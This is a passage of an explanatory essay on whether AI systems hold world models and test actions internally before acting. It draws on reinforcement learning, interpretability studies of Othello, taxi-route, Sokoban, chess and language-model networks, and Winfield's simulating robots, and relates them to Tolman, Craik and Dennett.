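Dyna and the chess engine both use a model to find out what actions lead to, but at different times. The engine uses decision-time planning, which means it starts searching when it faces a position and can discard the results once it has moved. Dyna uses background planning, which improves stored values for many situations, most of which the agent isn't in. Sutton called this "execution-time planning" because it goes on while the agent is acting, not in a separate phase beforehand. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* still describes Dyna's behaviour as fully reactive because "no planning intervenes between perception and action". According to *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, this lets the agent act with minimal delay, however extensive a search the problem would otherwise need.

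This seems to count as inner trial, because the Dyna agent assessed the left turn on a model before making it again and avoided a shock as a result. At the fork itself, the agent is more like Dennett's creature that drops an option because of a bad feeling about it, except that the agent's equivalent of that feeling came from a simulated visit. If the strong version of Dennett's criterion requires the test to take place when the action comes up, Dyna fails it. Popper's phrase about hypotheses dying in our stead allows the test to happen earlier, even the night before.

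The timing affects what an agent can cope with. Dyna can use only what it has had time to rehearse, so news that arrives just before a choice may come too late. Lookahead can use the news immediately but needs time at the fork. An experimenter can tell the two apart by switching off rehearsal between the shock and the test, which should leave Dyna choosing at random without affecting lookahead. Limiting the time at the fork should impair lookahead but not Dyna. The distinction is not completely sharp, because a Dyna agent that paused at the fork and rehearsed only the turns in front of it, and what follows from them, would be looking ahead.

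Adams and Dickinson's rats had a day between the last dose of toxin and the lever test, and nobody could prevent rehearsal during that time. Their reluctance to press the lever therefore doesn't show whether they connected their new aversion to the pellets with the lever during that day or only when they saw the lever again.

Neither kind of planning protects an agent from an outdated model. Sutton let Dyna agents learn a short path for 1,000 steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one elsewhere. Dyna-Q agents took about 800 steps to find the new path. This was harder than Tolman's detour, because the new path had been closed until then, so the agents' models could not have included it. In another maze, Sutton opened a shortcut without changing the old route. The only agents that found the shortcut were those that got an imaginary bonus for actions they had not tried for a long time. The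 others kept to the old route because it was still the best one in their models whenever they rehearsed.

### What behaviour can settle

AI researchers have also built revaluation tests. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapts the idea from neuroscience experiments on people and animals. Agents first learn a space with two exits, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The larger reward then drops to 1, but the agents experience this change only in a small zone around that exit, which they can leave only through the exit itself. An agent that adapts will then head for the other exit from nearly everywhere outside the zone, including places it has not visited since the change. The agent is not told that the task has changed, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) points out.

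In a simple grid, an agent that learned a model and used it to recalculate all its values headed for the right exit as soon as it was back in the full space. Q-learning, a standard method that relies on cached values, kept failing for the equivalent of about 39,500 training steps. A third agent had the same kind of model as the first but used it to update only the value of its current location, and its failures came to about 1,700 steps. By Craik's criterion, the third agent's model is as good as the first's, so a wrong first choice is not evidence that an agent lacks a model.

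*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared three agents that learned models and did about equally well before the change. Only one adapted. Like Dyna, it used its model to revise the values of randomly chosen places. The other two earned nothing and mostly moved back and forth, which an observer might have taken for deliberation. An agent without a model did better than those two because it kept going to the old exit and collected a reward of 1.

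One of the agents that failed had a model that predicted two steps ahead as if the agent would keep its old habits. A successor representation has the same weakness over longer distances. For example, an agent that uses one, with a discount of 0.9 per step, might start in the middle of a corridor, five steps from each exit. Its habit is to go to an exit that used to be worth 4 and is now worth 1, while the other exit is worth 2. Its table gives a step towards the usual exit a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A step the other way gets only 0.9⁷, or 0.48, because the table's values are based on the old habit, under which the agent would turn round and reach the usual exit in seven steps. The agent therefore keeps to the usual exit, although walking to the other would be worth 2 × 0.59, or 1.18. This problem doesn't arise at Tolman and Gleitman's fork, because each turn commits the rat to one box.

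Different tests can therefore expose different mechanisms. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) criticizes the original test for its fixed rewards and unchanging layout, and proposes harder versions. In one, the rewards vary at random around 4 and 2. A single poor reward might then be bad luck, so it would be unreasonable to require the right choice straight after it. Wan and colleagues already allow long training after the change, provided it stays inside the zone. This is fair to agents like Dyna, but it drops Tolman's strict requirement that the first choice be right.

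A good behavioural test would probably have satisfied Tolman, but it cannot show that an agent meets Craik's criterion or the strong version of Dennett's. Van Seijen and colleagues note that very different internal processes may generate similar behaviour. They also deliberately exclude decision time from their measure, though it might have helped to distinguish lookahead from a stored answer.

### What to look for inside

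A researcher can find the internal evidence for Dyna or a chess engine by reading its program. A trained network has no line of code that defines a model, so the researcher has to look for one in the network's activity. Craik's criterion requires internal states that differ when situations or actions differ and that lead to the right results, preferably for actions the network has never tried. The researcher then has to alter those states and check whether the network's choices change to match.

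The strong version of Dennett's criterion is harder to test because it concerns an action that never happens. Before the agent chooses, the researcher would need to find the candidate action and a forecast of its result inside the agent, then change only the forecast. If the agent performs the action once the forecast is good, the bad forecast had prevented the action. The same intervention would have no effect on Dyna at the fork, because Dyna consults no forecast there. The researcher would have to intervene earlier, during rehearsal.

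## Evidence that AI systems hold a model and can reroute with it

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To find a square's current colour from a list of past moves, one has to work through the flips. This makes Othello a good game for testing whether a trained network contains a model of the board.

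Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games of Othello. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent before training. When they picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it, the figure was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

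### Reading a board out of a network

As the network processes the moves, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to guess from these numbers whether a square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe of Li and colleagues was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, while the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network. The difference suggests that the probe did not work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, as a powerful probe might, because it should then have done about as well on the untrained network.

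A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that such a probe works on the same network if it is trained to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. So a probe can fail because the researcher described the board in the wrong terms. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

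A probe can accurately read the board from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed from white to black, then let the network finish its calculation. They had to repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also used activations that still reflected the real board. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the board information was helping to produce those predictions.

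This meets much of Craik's criterion, because the network internally computes the correct next board from the current board and a move. But the network has no goal and makes no choices, so it has no use for a model of its own possible actions.

Others doubt that the network represents anything as orderly as a board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite evidence that an Othello network works by "bags of heuristics", or many separate local rules. When they retrained their own networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had squares wrong but still implied exactly the right legal moves. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were originally trained on.

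Local rules could still add up to a model in Craik's sense, just as the wheels in Kelvin's tide predictor together model a tide though no single wheel resembles one. But the rules must together give the right result, even in positions unlike those in training. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by forcing unexpected moves on two Othello networks. The network trained on random games still played legal games almost every time. The one trained on championship games failed immediately, so its rules seem to have covered only expert play.

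Language models, which learn by predicting the next word of ordinary text, can also build a small structure of relations from a few sentences. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The models answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. If they had attached "has mother Daisy" to Eve, they should have named Daisy as Eve's mother.

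The larger models could make such inferences even when the names were random strings of letters. They mostly stored each link separately and combined links when a question required it. This resembles a map of single steps more than a successor representation, which stores in advance where each step eventually leads. However, the tasks involved relationships rather than actions.

### Inferring a model from success

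Another argument that AI systems hold models doesn't require looking inside them. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. People often take their theorem to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that it proves much less. Conant and Ashby counted the fixed response as a model, even though it could be the same for every state. For example, a driver who keeps the brake pressed makes the car's position perfectly predictable without knowing anything about the road.

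Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result by requiring the agent to succeed at many goals. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The chances of what each action leads to must not change over time. The agent accepts goals made up of as many as *n* steps in order, including either-or goals. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *P* is the true chance that an action in one state leads to another, a questioner can recover an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices, with

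|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The questioner does this by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time. The agent's goal is to push the door ten times, returning to it after each push, and to have it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The questioner sets up the task so that the agent's actions reveal which half of the goal it is pursuing. When *r* is 6, the better bet is "more than 6", with a 65 per cent chance. When *r* is 7, it is "at most 7", with a 62 per cent chance. A perfect agent therefore switches bets when *r* goes from 6 to 7. Switching there is best only if the door opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

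The agent need not be very good. If it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, then by the formula, the estimate for the door is still within about 0.09 of the true value. In experiments with a small artificial world, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything or that act partly at random.

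The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The theorem also does not show how an agent decides, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy all their assumptions. The questioner could extract an accurate model from an agent that only looked up its answers in this table. Guthrie complained that Tolman's map did not explain the rat's actions, and a similar complaint applies here, because the map implied by an agent's actions may have played no part in producing them. A table of that size is impossible in practice, so a real agent with such wide competence probably has something more compact inside. But this is an argument from plausibility, and it applies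 only to agents that can handle many unfamiliar goals.

### Taxi routes and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues tested something like this competence in 2024, with networks trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. The first network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time between pairs of places it had not seen together.

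Vafa and colleagues then replaced some turns with randomly chosen legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

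The random-walk network's score fell to 51 per cent when researchers overrode 75 per cent of turns with the legal turn that the network rated least likely.

The first two networks behave like animals with strip maps, which Tolman attributed partly to repeating one route too often. Exploration seems to help networks avoid this behavior. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) found that a network trained on random walks through grids developed a map-like representation, while networks trained on shortest paths kept relying on the list of directions. Later training on exploratory walks improved one of the shortest-path networks but did not change its basic method.

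Even the random-walk network seemed to have a poor map. Vafa and colleagues compared pairs of routes that had reached the same corner and were headed for the same destination, so the same turns should have been possible after both. The network treated the two routes alike only about half the time. The map they drew from the network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much better, so occasional slips did not seem to explain the result.

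Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. They could read the taxi's position from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for nearly every intersection. To test whether the network used this information, they took rides that were one turn from the destination and changed the internal position to another intersection, from which a different turn would finish the ride. In 200 such cases, the network chose the turn that suited the edited position 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without an edit, and only 8 per cent of the time after an edit to a random intersection.

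They also inserted an intersection into the activations and gave the network a turn. For 77 per cent of streets, the intersection that became more active was the correct next one. This is close to what Craik's criterion requires.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to errors in how the network tracks its position. Its representations of different intersections overlap, and the signal for its current position weakens on long rides far from the destination, so its representation can shift to the wrong intersection. In their version of the test with the least likely turns, the network reached its destination 63 per cent of the time. Continually reinforcing the correct position raised this to 72 per cent, which supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of the rides still failed. By contrast, the networks trained on shortest routes had poor internal maps as well as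 poor routes.

The random-walk network does well by Craik's criterion, but the result is harder to judge by Tolman's. The network had trained on 91 million rides, or more than 400,000 passes along the average street, so it had ample practice at continuing from odd places. The streets also stayed the same throughout the test. A forced turn puts the taxi somewhere unexpected, whereas Tolman and Honzik's rats had to learn that a path was closed and work out which other path the closure ruled out.

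Beckmann and colleagues found one mechanism in the network that favours legal turns at the current corner and another, a kind of compass, that favours turns towards the destination. Together these could get a taxi across most of Manhattan without comparing any routes, so the network may not need to work out a route.

### Learning to predict without learning the law

In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict a system also learns the law behind it. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then retrained it to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, none of them close to Newton's law of gravitation. A comparison program that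 received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to make their networks more robust. A network given the last 100 positions then represented the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's account. A network given only the last two represented the force on the planet, as in Newton's, but predicted orbits less accurately.

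Their evidence comes from probes, so it shows that the second network contains information about force, but not that the network uses this information. The contrast still helps in applying Craik's criterion. A network that fits an ellipse to past positions resembles Kelvin's tide predictor, which contains nothing about gravity. Either is a good model for forecasting. But if something knocked the planet off course, the old ellipse would be useless, while a calculation from the current force would still work. An agent needs the second kind of model to predict the effects of its own actions.

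### Language models in rooms and mazes

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early attempt to give language models Tolman's tests, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. They described small worlds in words to eight models, including GPT-4. In one, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds 50 dollars.

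A revaluation test then places the visitor in room 3 and raises the prize in room 5 to 100 dollars. Another version keeps the prizes the same but switches the doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. In both versions, room 1 becomes the right choice from the lobby. An agent relying on cached values would choose room 2 both times. An agent using a successor representation would choose correctly after the prize changes but not after the doors are switched.

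The models did reasonably well in simple worlds, where remembering a route was enough. In others they invented connections that did not exist or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues tried to avoid questions that might have been in the models' training data. They adapted experiments that had used pictures or videos and had never appeared as text, and they checked that GPT-4 could not draw the maps when given references to the original papers. But the prompts have been public since 2023, so a current model may have been trained on them, and correct answers now would be weaker evidence than they would have been then.

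Some more recent tests also report failures. In *MazeEval* (2025), models moved through mazes with a full record of their path. They seldom hit walls, but every failed run ended because the model visited the same square at least ten times. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini and three other models could not reliably solve even simple mazes when they had only the raw history of their moves and observations, with no way to draw a map or take notes. The experiment did not include stronger models.

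*CheeseBench* (2026) compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with rodents on classic laboratory tasks. The models did worse, but the rodents had already had many training sessions, while the models were new to the tasks. These results give little idea of what the leading systems of late 2026 can do. They also mostly reflect the models' trouble keeping track of an unfamiliar maze. Tolman was interested in what an agent does at a later stage, when a maze it has learned changes.

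Tolman's latent learning has an AI counterpart too. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026), language models first trained on their own answers, without any checks or rewards. They improved during this phase, and again once rewards began. In Blodgett's experiment, by contrast, the rats' errors hardly fell until the food appeared. A language model also already has a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training, so the unrewarded phase may have made existing knowledge easier to use instead of adding any.

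A 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models can form a representation of something described in a prompt but sometimes fail to use it when a task requires it. A wrong turn by a language model is therefore weak evidence that it has no map, much as not taking the shortcut was weak evidence that people who could draw the sunburst maze had no map.

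## Evidence that AI systems test actions internally before acting

The strong version of Dennett's criterion requires an agent to consider a bad action and reject it because of the result it predicts. An agent can have an accurate map and use it to reroute without ever doing this. Some robots are designed to do it, which makes them a useful comparison for trained networks, whose inner workings nobody designed.

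### Robots that simulate their next move

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built a small wheeled robot that runs a simulation of itself and its surroundings. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield calls it "an artificial Popperian Creature". The robot repeats this loop every half second:

1. A tracking system reports where the robot and its neighbours are.
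2. A simulator takes each of about 30 possible next moves and works out what would happen over the following ten seconds, including what the other robots would do.
3. An evaluator scores each outcome for danger.
4. The robot's controller picks the move with the best score.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) illustrates the scoring with a robot and a person both heading for a hole. Danger scores run from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

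| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into the person at low speed before they reach the hole.

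In the experiments, the hole was virtual and a second robot stood in for the person. The first trial, which used only the first robot, shows a clear case of rejection. The robot's ordinary rule for approaching its goal would have taken it straight into the hole, but the simulation ruled that move out, and the robot went round every time. In the second trial, it always intercepted the other robot in time.

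In the third trial, the robot had two other robots to save. According to Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, it saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. It would start towards one robot, then turn towards the other, and lose too much time. The robot had finished its simulations each time it turned, and nothing in its program committed it to its previous choice, though an observer might have taken the turning for a rat's hesitation at a fork.

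A later experiment, in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), sent a robot down a corridor in which five others were moving. The program gave each position the robot could head for a basic value, which was higher nearer the far end. If the simulation predicted that another robot would come within 22 centimetres on the way to a position, the program subtracted a hundred times the highest basic value from that position's value. Suppose the best position is worth 5 and the next best 4. If the way to the first is dangerous, its value drops to −495 and the robot heads for the second.

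In 54 runs with real robots, the robot that used a simulation spent 2.0 per cent of its time too close to another robot, compared with 25.2 per cent for a robot that only reacted to obstacles. It also took 32 seconds instead of 20 and travelled 2.65 metres instead of 1.93. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the simulating robot, because it knew where every robot was, while the reactive robot had only infrared sensors with a range of a few centimetres. A reactive robot with the same information might also have done better.

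The paper quotes Craik's passage on the small-scale model, and the robot fits that description well because its simulator runs the same control program as the real robots. It meets Tolman's criterion less well. The engineers programmed the layout of the arena into the simulator, so the robot could not learn that a route had closed. Over a long enough period, nearly every move leads to a close encounter, and a robot that rejected all such moves would never set off, so the engineers limited each simulation to between 7.5 and 15 seconds.

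It is harder for a robot to simulate other robots well when they run simulations too. In Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment*, two such robots approaching each other sometimes kept moving into each other's way, like two people trying to pass on a pavement.

### Language-model agents that predict before they click

An agent built on a language model can go through a similar loop, with its predictions written in words. WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues described in 2024, operates websites. It lists a few possible actions, such as clicking a button, and uses a language model to describe what would probably happen after each. It then scores these descriptions and performs the action with the best score. It did better than an agent that acted without such predictions.

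This design meets the strong criterion whenever predicting a bad outcome makes the agent drop an action it would otherwise have performed. Suppose an agent comparing flights considers clicking "Continue" and predicts that this will charge the customer's card. It can then look for another button. A researcher could replace the prediction with "shows a summary of the booking" and see whether the agent now clicks "Continue".

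The quality of the inner model is a bigger problem here than in the corridor, because Winfield's simulator contained the other robots' actual program, while a language model has to guess how an unfamiliar website works. If the language model expects every button to open a harmless page, the agent will test its actions internally without rejecting any of them.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

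Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck against a wall. This makes the game a good place to look for evidence that an agent tests actions internally, because an agent that learns only by acting cannot undo a bad push.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained a network on the game without giving it a model or a search program. It learned from reward alone, but its design let it process each position several times before moving. They concluded that it had learned to plan, partly because it solved more levels when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move. All of this evidence came from the network's behaviour, so other researchers looked inside networks of the same design.

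Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict two things from the network's activity at each square: whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, and whether the agent would later step onto it, and from where. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved along them.

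To find out whether these plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the squares of the short route as never visited and the first step of the long route as planned. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 99 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 81 per cent. Alterations of similar size in random directions succeeded in 28 per cent of cases for walking and 4 per cent for pushing a box.

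These results show that the plan guides the agent, but not that the agent tested alternatives. A driver can follow a planned route without having considered any other. Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, but their evidence for this is weaker. In some examples, the probes first show a shorter route that would not work, and a moment later a longer one that would. The network seems to have rejected the first route, but it may only have been correcting a rough first guess.

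Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that six "thinking steps", during which the agent sees the board but stays put, improved its success rate by 4.7 per cent. On levels it could solve only with this extra time, it otherwise put the first box on a target about four steps too early. During the wait, the plans that the probes decoded became longer and more accurate. These results leave the same doubt, because extra time would help an agent whether it was comparing several plans or slowly extending a single one.

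The network had also learned to gain planning time by sometimes walking in a circle near the start of a level, although every step slightly reduced its reward. Its plans improved about 60 per cent faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

One result in the 2024 paper comes closer to showing the agent rejecting an action. Taufeeque and colleagues altered the planned direction of a box on difficult levels, and the agent usually followed the altered plan only if the new push would not get the box stuck. It may have assessed the new push and rejected it when it was bad. They suggest a more mundane explanation, that they had changed the plan at one square while the rest of the network's activity was still inconsistent with the change. They also looked for a separate estimate of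 each plan's quality and did not find one. With low confidence, they concluded that the network does not search by generating several plans and picking the best.

### A route that loses before the agent moves

A year later, much the same team worked out how the network builds its plans (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They found that particular parts of its memory each represent one direction of movement. Strong activity at a square in the "right" part, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these parts had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 58 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when they did the same to the other parts.

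The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections that extend these routes encode where a push in each direction would take a box, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. When a route runs into an obstacle, activity there becomes negative, and the same connections carry the negative value back along the path, erasing the route. Another route can then replace it.

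When two routes from the same box both work, they suppress each other until only one is left. In a simplified example, the routes start with strengths of 0.52 and 0.50, and on each pass the stronger gains half the difference between them while the weaker loses the same amount. The difference doubles with each pass, so even this tiny initial gap leaves the strengths at 0.83 and 0.19 after five passes. In a level with two equally good routes, the real network settled on one within a couple of steps. After Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

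This is the best evidence so far that a network nobody programmed to search can reject an option internally. The losing route is active first and then suppressed, whereas the simulated rat in Martinet and colleagues' model never considered path 2. The 2025 paper also suggests that the earlier search for a separate estimate of value failed because the activity that represents a route also seems to reflect how promising it is.

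The assessment is fairly crude, though. The network can detect that a route is blocked, but it does not compare the lengths of two open routes. It tends to take the shorter one because it connects to the target sooner. The experiment with the removed connections also involved two good routes, so it shows only how the network chooses between them. A more direct test of Dennett's criterion would remove only the negative signal at an obstacle and check whether the agent then pushed the box along the blocked route.

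### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, combines a trained network with a programmed search through possible moves. The search makes the whole engine Popperian by design. The network can also play strongly without the search, choosing a move in a single pass, but it is much less obvious whether the network tests moves internally when it does so.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave a chess network about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. They then replaced the stronger network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly different position. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Disturbing it in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower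 a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. On the logarithmic scale they used, disturbing the most sensitive unrelated square had less than a third of that effect.

They also found a connection that carries information from the square of that later move back to the square of the first move, and a probe could identify the later move with 92 per cent accuracy. So the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one. This is prediction along a single line of play, and the experiment didn't test whether the network compared that line with another.

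Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. When Cruz disturbed the square of one move's follow-up, the network often became more likely to choose the other move. This comes close to changing only the forecast for one option, but the disturbance may have changed more, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Both moves were also good, so the network had no bad option to reject.

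A network can also reject the right option after looking ahead correctly. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some middle layer but preferred a different move by the end. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead was working normally, and the network found the rest of the solution once the correct first move had been played.

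Most of the correct moves sacrificed a piece. The network usually chose a quieter move instead, even though in 97 per cent of cases it rated its winning chances higher when shown the position after the correct move than when shown the position after its own. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened its preference for safe play, it found the correct move in 72 per cent of the puzzles.

These puzzles show why the cause of a rejection matters. The network had a candidate move, represented what would follow it and then dropped it, which looks like testing the move internally. But it dropped the move because of a general preference for safety, much as Dennett's intermediate creature drops an option because it smells bad. The network had the right expectation and still acted wrongly, which fits Guthrie's objection that an expectation doesn't by itself explain action.

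### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhyme words before it writes the second line of a couplet, rather than improvising until the last word and then looking for one that fits. Features of its activity that stand for these words become active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one word and activated the feature for another, the model ended the second line differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect.

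*What's the plan?* (2026) separates two parts of such planning. In forward planning, the model represents a property of a later word. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. Both seem to happen. In many models, adding a suitable pattern of activity at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, got a less uniform result. They could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger ones. But when they replaced that activity with activity from another couplet, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The two findings are compatible because adding a strong signal shows that a model can use information placed at the line break, while replacing what is already there tests whether the model normally relies on it.

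Even in Claude, this is better evidence that the model has a goal than that it tests ways of reaching it. Suppose the first line ends in "night", and features for "light" and "sight" are both active before the model uses "light". To reject "sight" in Dennett's sense, the model would also have to work out what sort of line "sight" would lead to and drop the word because that line would be worse. It may instead use "light" because that word is more strongly associated with "night". The active features show that the model represents both words, but not that it compares them, and the same is true of the sweeps in a rat's hippocampus.

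### Trials in writing

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this can look like a clear case of inner trial. An agent asked to free up disk space might write: "I could delete the old backup. But the new one hasn't finished, so a crash would lose everything. I'll clear the temporary files instead." The text contains an option, a consequence and a rejection. Bush and colleagues liken how their Sokoban network revises its plans to the self-correction in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reward.

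The written reasoning might still not have determined the choice. The model could already have favoured clearing the temporary files, perhaps because that is the usual advice, and then written a justification. The rhyme experiments show that the end of a line can be fixed before the model writes any of it, and the chess network rejected good moves for reasons unrelated to its look-ahead. A similar preference inside a language model might not appear in its written reasoning.

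Experimenters can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the text. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model answer. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Those models are old now, and the result probably varies with how developers train a model to reason, but the variation across tasks is still a good reason to judge each case separately.

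For the agent with the full disk, the experimenter would learn most by replacing "the new one hasn't finished" with "the new one finished an hour ago", leaving out the agent's conclusion and letting it continue. If it now deletes the old backup, the predicted loss had stopped it before. If it still clears the temporary files, the written trial probably made no difference, although the agent might have found another good reason to leave the backup alone. Repeating the test with many such changes would help separate these possibilities.

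Where the text does control the choice, it is unclear which floor of Dennett's tower the agent belongs on. Words are the chief tool of Gregorian creatures. Winfield (2007), in *Walterian Creatures*, says their advantage is that they don't have to test every hypothesis themselves, because others have already done so and can pass on the results. A language model has learned from an enormous record of other people's trials. If it writes "never delete a backup before the new one is complete" and obeys, it is using a result that somebody else obtained and has not tested anything itself.

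If the agent instead works out what a crash would do to these particular files, it is running a Popperian test with Gregorian tools, as people do when they talk a problem through. In Dennett's tower, every Gregorian creature is already Popperian, but a language model need not follow that order. It could repeat other people's warnings fluently and still predict the effects of its own next action poorly.
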